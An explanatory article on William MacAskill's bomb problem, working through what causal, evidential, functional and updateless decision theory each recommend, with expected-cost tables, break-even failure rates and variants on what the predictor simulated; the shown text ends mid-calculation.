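# The bomb problem: should an agent act on a note left by a long-dead predictor?

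## What is the bomb problem, and where did it come from?

The bomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options when she may be unsure what each will bring. The philosopher William MacAskill published it in 2019, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, as an objection to a theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had proposed two years earlier. According to MacAskill, their theory requires you to pick up a box that you know has a bomb in it, when the alternative would cost you only $100. Many defenders of the theory agree that it requires this, and they think you should pick up the box.

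### The case

Two open boxes, Left and Right, stand in front of you, and you must take one. Left has a live bomb in it. If you take Left, the bomb will go off and you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but you have to pay $100 to take it.

Long ago, a predictor who is now dead ran a simulation of you to work out which box you would choose. If she expected you to take Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she expected you to take Left, she put nothing there, so you could take it safely and for free. Her failure rate is 1 in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴). She also left you a note saying that she expected you to take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

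Everyone else in the universe is gone. Your life is happy, but you will never meet another agent, and nobody will ever predict what you do again. Which box should you take?

Most of these details rule out an easy answer. Since you are alone, nobody will hear that you took Left, so you can't win a reputation for sticking to your plans or set an example, and you can't hope that someone will put out the fire. If there were more predictors, an agent who took Right once might find that the next one had planned for it, and a defender of Left could count those future losses against Right. MacAskill removes those losses by specifying that nobody will predict you again. The happy life makes death a real loss. And because the predictor is long dead, you can't bargain with her, change what she did, or ask her what she meant by the note.

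The simulation ties the prediction to your own way of deciding. A predictor could be fairly accurate without simulating you. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that, in a related puzzle, Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other. Functional decision theorists give no special weight to a prediction of that kind, so a version of the bomb case with such a predictor would not work as an objection to their theory.

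The predictor's failure rate has to be tiny but not zero. If the predictor never erred, an agent who takes Left whatever she sees could never find a bomb there, so a story in which she finds one would be contradictory. A failure rate of 10⁻²⁴ makes this possible but extremely unlikely.

### Newcomb's problem

The bomb problem descends from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Newcomb's problem as follows. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time, and who has since left, put the million in box B if and only if she expected you to take only that box. You can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

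| Your choice | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that you get $1,000 more by doing so whatever the predictor predicted, and nothing you do now can change the prediction. The argument for taking only one is that people who do so nearly always get $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

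In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), you can see into both boxes before you choose. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes were full. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the most common answer is to take the $1,000 when both boxes are full, since the million is already there and you can have the extra thousand as well. They would still leave it, and they point out that the kind of agent who would take the thousand finds box B empty in 99 cases out of 100.

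The bomb problem is close to this transparent version, with a threat in place of the prize. But in the transparent version, an accurate predictor would fill box B for an agent who would leave the $1,000. In the bomb problem, an agent who would take Left after reading the note seems to face a bomb there only because the predictor made a mistake. Her policy has already failed by the time she has to act on it, which is a large part of why the case strikes people as so much worse. Drescher's version also specifies that the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing two full boxes, while MacAskill's text leaves open what the simulated you saw before choosing.

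### Four decision theories

According to all the theories in dispute, an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility measures how much she values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. In the two formulas below, a is an act, o an outcome, U(o) its utility, and x everything the agent has observed.

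Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The term do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means you imagine setting your act to a and changing only what is causally downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are not downstream of your choice, so your probability p that the box is full is the same whether you imagine taking one box or two. Two-boxing therefore wins by $1,000 whatever p is. The same reasoning applies when you can see the contents, so a causal decision theorist who sees MacAskill's bomb takes Right.

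Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that gives the highest expected utility once you condition on everything you know and on doing that act:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

Under evidential decision theory, an act can count as good partly because it is good news. One-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is strong evidence that the money is in box B, though it doesn't put the money there, so evidential decision theorists one-box. In the transparent version they take both boxes, because they have already seen that box B is full. That observation is part of x, so their choice gives no further evidence about the contents. For the same reason, they take Right in the bomb problem.

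EDT has a well-known difficulty of its own, the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes people both to love smoking and to develop lung cancer. Smoking would then be bad news about your health without doing it any damage, and the standard form of EDT tells you to abstain. Causal decision theorists find this absurd, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. (Some versions of EDT avoid the result, but these end up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as well.)

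Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to recommend both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem by a single rule. You choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best if every process computing or modelling that procedure gave the same output. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 you can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both answers depend on the same sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, such as an agent and an accurate model of her. A good predictor is like the second calculator. A lesion doesn't compute or model your decision, so FDT treats its link with smoking as a mere correlation and ignores it.

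FDT also differs from the older theories in how an agent uses an observation, and the bomb problem depends on this difference. A causal or evidential decision theorist who sees a bomb rules out every possibility in which there is no bomb. A functional decision theorist instead asks what her procedure should output when given that observation, and she counts the consequences wherever something computes or models the procedure on that input. If the predictor's simulation is one of those places, she also counts the consequences of the simulation's choice, which helped determine whether there would be a bomb. MacAskill therefore concludes that FDT tells you to take Left.

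FDT requires asking what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output. Since the procedure is a mathematical function with a fixed output, this means supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of how to do this, and they call working out which things subjunctively depend on which perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MacAskill argues in his post that without such an account FDT is less a theory than "a promissory note". His bomb objection doesn't rely on that complaint, because there he grants that you and the simulation run the same procedure and criticizes what follows.

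Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT. It began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. The post did not use the name UDT, as *Timeline of decision theory* notes. Dai asks you to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives a string of data, everything it has ever perceived or remembered, and must return an output. The algorithm considers every world it cares about, finds the places where something runs it on that same data, and returns the output that makes those worlds go best overall. It never uses the data to revise its probabilities for the worlds.

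Dai works this through for counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted five months earlier. You start with $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks you for the $100. On tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on heads. If she predicts reliably, an agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who would refuse ends up with $100 either way. An agent running Dai's algorithm pays the $100 even after seeing the coin land heads, when paying can no longer gain it anything.

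*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formally sets out a later form of UDT, in which the agent chooses a policy before she observes anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make, such as each note she might find. She compares every possible policy, picks the one with the highest expected utility by the prior, and then does what it prescribes for the observation she makes. The prior is the set of probabilities that hold before she sees the note or the contents of the boxes.

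Updateless agents still use what they observe, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. MacAskill takes updatelessness roughly as advice to ignore what you learn. In his example, your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argues that, judged by the prior, you should still order avocado, which is silly. Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied under the post that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever you turn out to like, so an agent with that policy orders hummus. Updateless agents act differently from others only when what they would do after one observation affects how well things go in cases where they never make it, as with the coin and perhaps the bomb.

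Most people who argue about the bomb problem put FDT and UDT on the same side. Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories and UDT as a more concrete member of that family. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT, like UDT, compares policies, although the equations in their paper compare single acts.

### How the dispute began

By 2019 many people on LessWrong took FDT and its relatives very seriously. Academic decision theorists mostly did not, but few had explained why in public. One who had was Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argued that the rational choice in the transparent Newcomb problem is to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees you $1,000 more. Almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, but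 Schwarz didn't think this made taking one box rational.

MacAskill wrote the post after Carl Shulman, a researcher with friends on both sides of the disagreement, suggested they try a quick way of getting to the bottom of it. In the post, MacAskill apologised for being sloppier than he would be in a philosophy paper. The bomb problem was the first of his several objections to FDT. He used it to argue that FDT violates what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, roughly, the principle that an agent who is certain how every option will turn out should take the best one. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, later presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. MacAskill had read a version of that paper before he wrote the post.

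The argument resumed in August 2025, when a LessWrong post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, defended FDT. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, quoted MacAskill's case in full and called the recommendation to take Left crazy. Early in July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed a compromise, in which FDT is an account of what you should bind yourself in advance to do. On this reading, FDT still has you take the bomb.

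### The open box and the note

MacAskill's text gives you two sources of knowledge about the bomb. The boxes are open, so you can presumably see it in Left, and you also have the predictor's note. The text never makes clear how much your knowledge depends on each, and readers have made opposite assumptions about this.

One commenter under MacAskill's post calls the note "just set-dressing" and says that fitting both boxes with glass windows would leave every conclusion unchanged. Another commenter thinks the note is what needs explaining, since the predictor is gone, you can't ask her what she meant, and a note that looks helpful may not be honest. This commenter concludes that you learn "absolutely nothing" from the note, and that you should take Left and rely on the trillion-trillion-to-one odds. The same commenter declined to discuss the glass windows, saying that they made it a completely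 different problem, possibly with a different answer.

If you can see the bomb and trust your eyes, you know what taking Left will do to you, and the note adds only the predictor's reasons for putting the bomb there. If the note is all you have, the first question is how likely it is to be true. An agent who gave it no weight would have to guess what the predictor had expected her to do, and even a causal decision theorist might then have grounds to take Left.

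The choice of reading also affects whom the predictor simulated. She may have simulated someone looking at a bomb, someone reading a note, or someone who had seen neither, and a prediction about one of these people might not hold for the others. The July 2026 post on commitment theory calls the original case "a bit confusing and underspecified" for reasons like these. In its rewritten version, there is no note, the boxes are transparent, you can see the bomb, and the predictor forecast what you would do "when faced with exactly this situation". These changes settle questions that MacAskill left open, and an agent who would take Left in the rewritten case may have good reason to take Right in his version.

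## What does each decision theory recommend, and why?

MacAskill gives a price for Right and a failure rate for the predictor, but he doesn't put a figure on how bad it would be to burn to death. The calculations below, which are not MacAskill's, assume for illustration that death is as bad for you as losing $10 million.

His text also leaves open two points that affect the answers. First, we assume that the note is certainly true, so if it announces a bomb in Left (the "bomb note"), there is one. Second, we assume that the predictor made a with-note prediction, meaning that she simulated you reading the bomb note and predicted that you would choose as the simulated you did. A without-note prediction would change some of the results. We also assume that if she expected you to take Left, she left that box empty and wrote a note saying it was empty (the "all-clear note"). Her failure rate is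 10⁻²⁴ whichever box you tend to choose.

### Choosing after you have read the note

Once you have read the bomb note, your probability that Left holds a bomb is 1. Under CDT it stays at 1 whichever box you imagine taking, because neither act puts the bomb there or removes it:

EU(Left) = −$10,000,000

EU(Right) = −$100

You take Right.

EDT also recommends Right. Taking Left would ordinarily be excellent evidence that the predictor had expected Left, but you already know from the note that she expected Right. Taking Left now would only show that her prediction was wrong. The probability of a bomb in Left is still 1, so you are again comparing a loss of $10 million with a loss of $100.

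Neither calculation uses the failure rate or anything else about the predictor, as Demski points out in his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If there had never been a predictor, and you just knew that Left would kill you and Right would cost $100, CDT and EDT would treat the decision problem as the same as MacAskill's. FDT would treat it as radically different, and an FDT agent would take Right, as CDT and EDT agents would.

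### Choosing a policy by the prior

Under UDT you compare policies by the prior. A policy has to cover both notes, so there are four of them.

| On the bomb note | On the all-clear note | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Right | Left | just under $100 |
| Left | Right | just over $100 |
| Right | Right | $100 |

Suppose your policy is to take Left on either note. The predictor will almost certainly expect Left, leave the box empty and write the all-clear note, and you will take Left for nothing. You find the bomb note only if she makes a mistake, and then your policy kills you. The expected cost is

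10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁷,

or a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar.

Now suppose that your policy is to take Right on the bomb note and Left on the all-clear note. The predictor will almost certainly expect Right and put a bomb in Left, and you will pay $100 to avoid it. If she makes a mistake you find the all-clear note and pay nothing. The expected cost is

(1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100,

which is $100 for all practical purposes. The other two policies have you pay $100 to avoid a box that you know to be empty, and none of the theories recommends that.

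So the best policy by the prior is to take Left whichever note the agent finds. An agent who follows UDT still takes Left after reading the bomb note, because she never recalculates with the probability of a bomb set to 1.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 reply to MacAskill, argues for Left by counting situations. Out of a trillion trillion, an agent whose decision theory makes her take Left survives without paying in all but one. This count is correct given a with-note prediction. But a critic can accept every figure in the table and still take Right, because the table gives averages over both notes and you are holding one of them. The two sides disagree about whether the average should still guide you, and more arithmetic won't settle that.

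Demski describes the same split in terms of games. You can treat the bomb problem as a single-player game in which some moves are the player's and others are chance events. FDT recommends the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the game. To get CDT's recommendation, you have to add a requirement that game theorists call subgame optimality, which means that the strategy must also be the best one from every later point, including points the player will almost never reach, such as facing a bomb when her strategy is to take Left.

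### How FDT treats the note

FDT compares possible outputs of your decision procedure. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here V is the utility of the outcome, E(V | …) is its expected value, and argmaxₐ gives the act a with the highest expected value. P stands for your probabilities and x for what you have observed. G is a graph of what depends on what, including both causal dependence and dependence through a shared computation.

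On the left side of the equation, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the theory recommends. The same expression on the right side is a variable in your model of the world, which stands for whatever your decision procedure outputs when it receives x. You set this variable to Left, work out what else would be different, and then do the same for Right.

The paper's formula for CDT includes a term that conditions on the observation x, while its formula for FDT does not. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that in FDT a new observation changes which variable you set, but not your probabilities. The bomb problem has one variable for your output on the bomb note and another for your output on the all-clear note. Since you are holding the bomb note, you set the first.

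FDT recommends Left. If you set the output of your decision procedure to Left, the predictor expects Left with probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴, because the simulated you read the same note and ran the same procedure. The Left box is then empty, you find the all-clear note, and you take Left for free. With probability 10⁻²⁴ she gets it wrong, you find the bomb note, and you die, so the expected cost is $10⁻¹⁷. If you set the output to Right, the predictor almost certainly expects Right and you pay $100.

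These figures match those in the top two rows of the table, because you would take Left on the all-clear note in either case. So the formula above and the version of FDT that compares whole policies give the same result here.

When Yudkowsky and Soares apply their formula to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the printed expression conditions on the observation that box B is full. Under that condition, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B would be worth $1,000,000, so FDT would recommend taking both, as CDT does. But their calculation leaves the condition out. It includes the possibility that the agent finds box B empty, and it gives about $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 behind and $11,000 for taking it. They also state explicitly that an FDT agent doesn't condition on what she sees. The condition in the printed expression looks like a mistake, but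 if it belonged there, FDT would recommend taking Right in the bomb problem and MacAskill would have no objection.

An FDT agent who reads the bomb note believes that there is a bomb in Left and that taking Left will kill her. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish such beliefs from the "hypotheticals" she builds to compare her options, which they liken to notes on scratch paper. In the hypothetical where her procedure outputs Left, she almost certainly never gets a bomb note. She ranks her outputs by these hypotheticals and then acts on the ranking in her actual situation. MacAskill is therefore right to say that she takes Left knowing what will happen to her.

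FDT doesn't simply tell you to do whatever makes bad notes rare, as XOR blackmail, a different puzzle in the 2017 paper, shows. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty knows whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter in only two cases: the house is clean and you will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and you will not pay. She explains all this in the letter.

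An agent who would pay receives the letter only when her house is clean, and an agent who would refuse receives it only when she has termites. An EDT agent pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence of a clean house. An FDT agent refuses, even though any letter she gets will then mean she has termites. Her policy affects when the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so a policy of paying would cost her $1,000 whenever the house was clean. In the bomb problem, by contrast, the predictor uses the agent's policy to decide whether to plant the bomb.

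### The noteless version

In a variant of the problem, the Left box is closed and there is no note, so you have to choose without knowing whether the box contains a bomb. The predictor simulated you choosing without knowing this either.

| Your choice | Bomb in Left | Left is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −$10,000,000 | $0 |
| Right | −$100 | −$100 |

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, neither choice is better in both columns, so everything depends on the probability of a bomb.

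Under EDT you work out that probability separately for each act. If you take Left, the predictor almost certainly expected Left, so the probability of a bomb is 10⁻²⁴ and the expected cost is $10⁻¹⁷. If you take Right, you pay $100. An EDT agent therefore takes Left. (Yudkowsky and Soares mention an exception for Newcomb's problem that also applies here. EDT doesn't consider acts that have probability zero, so an agent who was already certain that she would take Right could not even evaluate Left.)

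CDT's recommendation depends on the probability p that there is a bomb in Left. Your choice has no effect on whether the bomb is there, so you use the same p for both options. Left has an expected cost of p × $10,000,000 and Right costs $100, so Left is better if p is below 1 in 100,000 and Right is better if p is above it.

But p depends on what you expect yourself to do. If you are confident that you will take Left, you should be confident that the predictor foresaw this and put no bomb there, so p is tiny and CDT recommends Left. If you are confident that you will take Right, you should expect a bomb in Left, so CDT recommends Right. Each choice supports itself, and the CDT formula doesn't determine which one to make.

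Right has an advantage in practice because the two losses are so unequal. Suppose you start out thinking you are equally likely to take either box. Your probability of a bomb is then about one half, so Left has an expected cost of $5 million and you lean towards Right. Noticing this makes you more confident that there is a bomb. You would end up at Left only if you started with less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking Right.

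The noteless version is in this respect the reverse of Death in Damascus, which Levinstein and Soares use as an example of an unstable case for CDT. Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in and is waiting for you there, so as soon as you expect to go to one city, you have a reason to go to the other. In the noteless version, you can settle on either box, and CDT permits both choices even though one costs you $100 and the other almost nothing.

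Without the note, FDT and UDT still recommend Left. The only change in their calculations is that a policy of taking Right now costs exactly $100, because you can no longer get an all-clear note when the predictor makes a mistake.

| Theory | With a certain note | Noteless version |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Right | Left or Right, depending on what you expect to do |
| EDT | Right | Left |
| FDT and UDT | Left | Left |

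MacAskill's objection to FDT in the bomb problem depends on your knowing that the bomb is in Left. He does not object to taking Left when nobody knows what is in the boxes. He considers which decision theory he would want his child to follow in a world where long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes. If he didn't know what the boxes contained, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

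### Paying not to read the note

An EDT agent who doesn't know whether there is a bomb takes Left and almost certainly pays nothing. If she reads the bomb note first, she takes Right and pays $100. She might therefore prefer not to read it.

Suppose you follow EDT, the note is in a sealed envelope, and someone offers to burn it for a fee. Suppose also that the predictor simulated the whole episode, including this offer. If you have the note burned, she will almost certainly have foreseen that you would do so and then take Left, so Left will be empty. If you open the envelope, she will have asked what you would do on reading the bomb note. You would take Right, so there will almost certainly be a bomb in Left and you will pay $100.

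| What an EDT agent does | Expected cost, before any fee |
|---|---|
| Burns the note and takes Left | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Reads the note and acts on it | just under $100 |

An EDT agent will therefore pay almost $100 to have the note burned, even though it is true and relevant. If the fee is $99, she pays it, takes Left, and considers herself a dollar better off than if she had read the note for free.

This only works if the predictor took the offer into account. If she only predicted what you would do after reading the note, burning it doesn't change her prediction. An EDT agent that knows it would take Right after reading the note can then infer that Left almost certainly contains a bomb, so it has to pay for Right anyway and gains nothing by staying ignorant.

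Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar example to argue against EDT. They say that an EDT agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full. (Their example also seems to need a predictor who takes the blindfold into account. As they state the problem, the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, and a blindfold wouldn't change that.) They point out that, according to standard economic theory, a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. She can disregard a message she expects to be a lie, for example. They find it alarming that an EDT agent can expect to be worse off for learning more about her situation.

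A defender of EDT could reply that the economic principle applies only to information you can acquire without affecting the rest of the world or learning anything about it. Here the decision to open the envelope is itself evidence that there is a bomb. The EDT agent is avoiding a course of action that the predictor will have met with a bomb, and has no objection to knowing what is in the box. Someone might similarly avoid a negotiation in which the other side could take advantage of what she knew.

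An FDT agent takes Left whether or not she reads the note, so her expected cost is $10⁻¹⁷ either way and she won't pay anything to avoid reading it. A CDT agent would like to read the note, since she doesn't think reading it has any effect on the bomb. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a bomb and doesn't read the note, she will pay $100 for Right. If she reads it, she pays $100 only if there is a bomb, so her expected cost falls to $50. She would therefore pay up to $50 to read the note, while an EDT agent would pay almost $100 to burn it.

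Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they would plausibly endorse blindfolding yourself if it were important for getting more utility. They think the example counts against EDT because another theory gets the same benefit without a blindfold. In the bomb problem, FDT gets that benefit only because its followers will take Left even after reading the bomb note, so anyone who finds that unacceptable has less reason to be impressed by this advantage.

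### How reliable does the predictor have to be?

FDT and UDT don't always recommend Left. Let f be the failure rate and D the loss in dollars from taking the bomb. A policy of taking Left on the bomb note has an expected cost of f × D, and a policy of taking Right has an expected cost of (1 − f) × 100. The two are equal when

f × D = (1 − f) × 100

f × (D + 100) = 100

f = 100 / (D + 100).

If the predictor fails less often than this, FDT and UDT take Left. If she fails more often, they take Right.

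| Loss from the bomb | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,001 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,001 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000,001 |

If death is valued at $10 million, the break-even error rate is about 1 in 100,000. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is wrong 1% of the time, which is far above that. If she made the prediction in the bomb problem, a policy of taking Left would cost $100,000 on average and a policy of taking Right would cost $99, so FDT would recommend paying the $100 to take Right.

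The failure rate of MacAskill's predictor is about 10¹⁹ times lower than it needs to be for Left to be the better policy. Any remotely sensible value for a life gives the same result. At a failure rate of 10⁻²⁴, Right would be the better policy only if death were at least as bad as losing about 10²⁶ dollars.

Some people may feel that burning to death is worse than losing any sum of money. If it were infinitely bad, even the tiniest failure rate would make Right the better policy, and FDT would agree with the older theories in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that utilities are bounded so that every expected utility is finite. The assumption fits how people behave, since almost everyone accepts a slight risk of a horrible death for enough money or convenience.

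CDT and EDT have no break-even rate in the original case. Once you have read a note that is certainly true, both recommend Right however good or bad the predictor is. In the version without a note, EDT recommends Left if f is below 100/D, which is exactly 1 in 100,000 here.

### Are the stakes too extreme?

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the bomb problem makes FDT look bad by exploiting a bias unrelated to FDT. The commenter imagines a button that gives you $100 when you press it but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter says most people would not press it.

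If death is as bad as losing $10 million, refusing to press the button means giving up $100 to avoid an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁷. Refusing is a mistake on almost any view of how to weigh risks. If the people who refuse also reject Left, they may be reacting more to the thought of burning to death than to the merits of FDT.

The commenter gives no evidence of what most people would do, but *The fallacy of the one-sided bet*, a blog post by a teacher of decision analysis, offers some support for the idea. When the teacher asks students how much money they would want in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death, they commonly say that they wouldn't accept it for any amount. Yet these students will cross the street to save $1 on a purchase, at some risk of getting run over. That one-in-a-billion chance of death is a million billion times the failure rate of MacAskill's predictor.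 This is classroom experience and not a controlled study, but it suggests that people's first reactions to tiny risks of death are a poor guide to what they think such risks are worth.

The button is a fair comparison for the choice between policies. Adopting a policy of taking Left, like pressing the button, means accepting a tiny risk of death to save $100. But someone who has read the bomb note knows that Left will kill her, so she doesn't need any bias about small probabilities to prefer paying $100. The commenter's argument may explain why people underrate the policy in advance, but not why they are unwilling to follow it once they know there is a bomb.

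The stakes could also mislead people when one payoff matters far more than the other, by tempting them to choose the safe option out of fear and stop thinking about the rest of the case. The failure rate is also far outside anyone's experience. If everyone alive faced the bomb problem once, with a policy of taking Left, the chance that even one of them would find a bomb would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

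The same commenter proposes replacing the bomb with a fine of $1,000, and perhaps making the predictor less reliable. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. This is well below the break-even rate of 1 in 11, so FDT and UDT still recommend Left. A policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $99. CDT and EDT still recommend Right once you have read the note, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000.

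The change does weaken MacAskill's claim that FDT's advice in the bomb problem is much more implausible than even the worst advice CDT or EDT gives. That claim is easy to believe when the advice is to burn to death, but harder when it is to lose $900 more than you had to, especially compared with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which leaves CDT agents far poorer on average than one-boxers.

The smaller stakes also make it easier to picture the people who lose by taking Left. Of a thousand agents who would take Right on reading the note, about 990 would pay $100 each, for a total of $99,000. Of a thousand who would take Left on reading it, about 990 would pay nothing and 10 would pay the $1,000 fine, for a total of $10,000. The second group does far better overall, but each of those 10 people could have saved $900 by taking Right, and knew it when she chose.

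## Did the predictor simulate someone who had read the note?

In the calculations so far, FDT and UDT recommended Left because we assumed that the predictor had simulated you reading the bomb note. MacAskill doesn't say that she did. The simulated you might instead have read the all-clear note, or no note at all. In either case FDT recommends Right, so MacAskill's objection no longer applies.

### What readers noticed in 2019

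In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asked what the predictor's simulation of you sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left, so the predictor will expect you to take Left and leave the box empty. If you find a bomb there anyway, the predictor has made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. Dai thinks that you should then take Right and that UDT agrees, so its defenders have nothing to explain. He finds the case troubling only if the simulation sees a bomb, partly because you might then be the simulation.

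Stuart Armstrong, who has published academic work on decision theory, called the example "a bit underdefined", since the predictor both predicts your choice and tells you what she predicted. If she considered what you would do after reading that she expected Right, he thinks you should take Left. If she didn't consider that, and you just know that she expected Right, he thinks you should take Right.

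Armstrong compares this second situation to waking up in the middle of Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, you are stranded in a desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. In Armstrong's version, you wake up after the driver has decided to save you and must decide whether to pay. The driver normally bases his decision on whether you would pay, so the comparison fits the bomb problem only if he based it on something else, such as what you would have done had you never fallen asleep.

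Another commenter argued that the set-up is circular, because the predictor has to know which note you will read before she can predict your choice, and which note you read depends on her prediction.

The predictor could avoid the circle by leaving the note out of the simulation. She could also show the simulated you the bomb note every time, whichever note you will actually get, much as Drescher's predictor always asks about two full boxes. Or she could test both notes on the simulated you and look for one that will come true. The answer to the bomb problem depends on which method she used.

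### Leaving the note out

Suppose the predictor made a without-note prediction, meaning she simulated you facing a closed Left box with no note and saw which box you took. She then planted the bomb or didn't, and wrote a true note for the real you to read. As before, death is as bad for you as losing $10 million, and her failure rate is 10⁻²⁴.

Your policy now has to cover three situations: the bomb note, the all-clear note, and no note, which only the simulated you faces. We can assume you take Left on the all-clear note, since no theory recommends paying to avoid an empty box. That leaves four policies.

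| With no note | On the bomb note | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | $10⁻²² |
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Right | Right | just under $100 |
| Right | Left | just under $10 million |

If you would take Left with no note, the predictor almost certainly expects Left, and you get the all-clear note and pay nothing. You find the bomb note only if she makes a mistake. Taking Right at that point costs you $100, so the expected cost of planning to do so is

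10⁻²⁴ × $100 = $10⁻²².

Planning to take Left at that point has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷, as before, which is 100,000 times as much as planning to take Right. Both amounts are tiny, but UDT minimizes expected cost, so it recommends taking Right in response to the bomb note. If you would take Right with no note, taking Right in response to the bomb note is again much cheaper than taking Left.

In the earlier calculation, a policy of taking Left after reading the bomb note kept the bomb out of the box. Here the simulated you never read the bomb note, so the policy doesn't keep the bomb out. Its only effect is that you die if you ever find such a note.

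FDT also recommends Right in this case. Under FDT, you consider what would change if your decision procedure gave a different output on the bomb note. The simulation ran your procedure on a different input, so its choice would stay the same, and so would the predictor's decision about the bomb. CDT and EDT already recommended Right, so all the theories now agree, and none of them violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

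Their followers can still fare differently, even though they would all do the same thing if they found the bomb note. As we saw earlier, EDT, FDT and UDT agents take Left when there is no note, while a CDT agent who starts out undecided will probably settle on Right. The predictor will therefore probably plant a bomb for the CDT agent, who will then find the bomb note and pay $100. The others will almost always find the all-clear note and pay nothing.

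(This assumes that the simulated you doesn't know that the predictor always leaves a note for the real you. If she knew, the missing note would tell her that she was in a simulation.)

Little changes if the simulated you read the all-clear note or, as in Dai's example, saw an empty box. Any sensible agent takes Left in that situation, so the predictor expects Left from all of them. These agents find the bomb note only when the predictor makes a mistake, and they should then take Right.

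| What the simulated you saw | FDT and UDT on the bomb note |
|---|---|
| A closed box and no note | Right |
| The all-clear note, or an empty Left box | Right |
| The bomb note, or a bomb in Left | Left |

### Which prediction did MacAskill have in mind?

MacAskill's explanation of why FDT recommends Left suggests that he meant the predictor to have simulated someone who had read the note. He says that if your algorithm were to output Left now, it would also have output Left in the predictor's simulation. This follows only if the simulation received the same input as you, including the note, because an algorithm can output Left when there is no note and Right when a note announces a bomb.

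So a defender of FDT could accuse MacAskill of working out what FDT recommends without the note and then blaming FDT for that recommendation in the case with the note. The accusation would be fair if the predictor predicted what you would do without the note. But it doesn't defeat the objection, since MacAskill could specify that the simulated version of you had read the note. FDT would then recommend Left.

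Unclear text does not make FDT and UDT safe either. Suppose the prior probability is q that the predictor made a with-note prediction and 1 − q that she made a without-note prediction. Suppose also that you would take Left with no note.

If your policy is to take Left on the bomb note, she almost certainly expects Left whichever prediction she made, so the expected cost is $10⁻¹⁷. If your policy is to take Right on the bomb note, the expected cost is about

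q × $100 + (1 − q) × $10⁻²².

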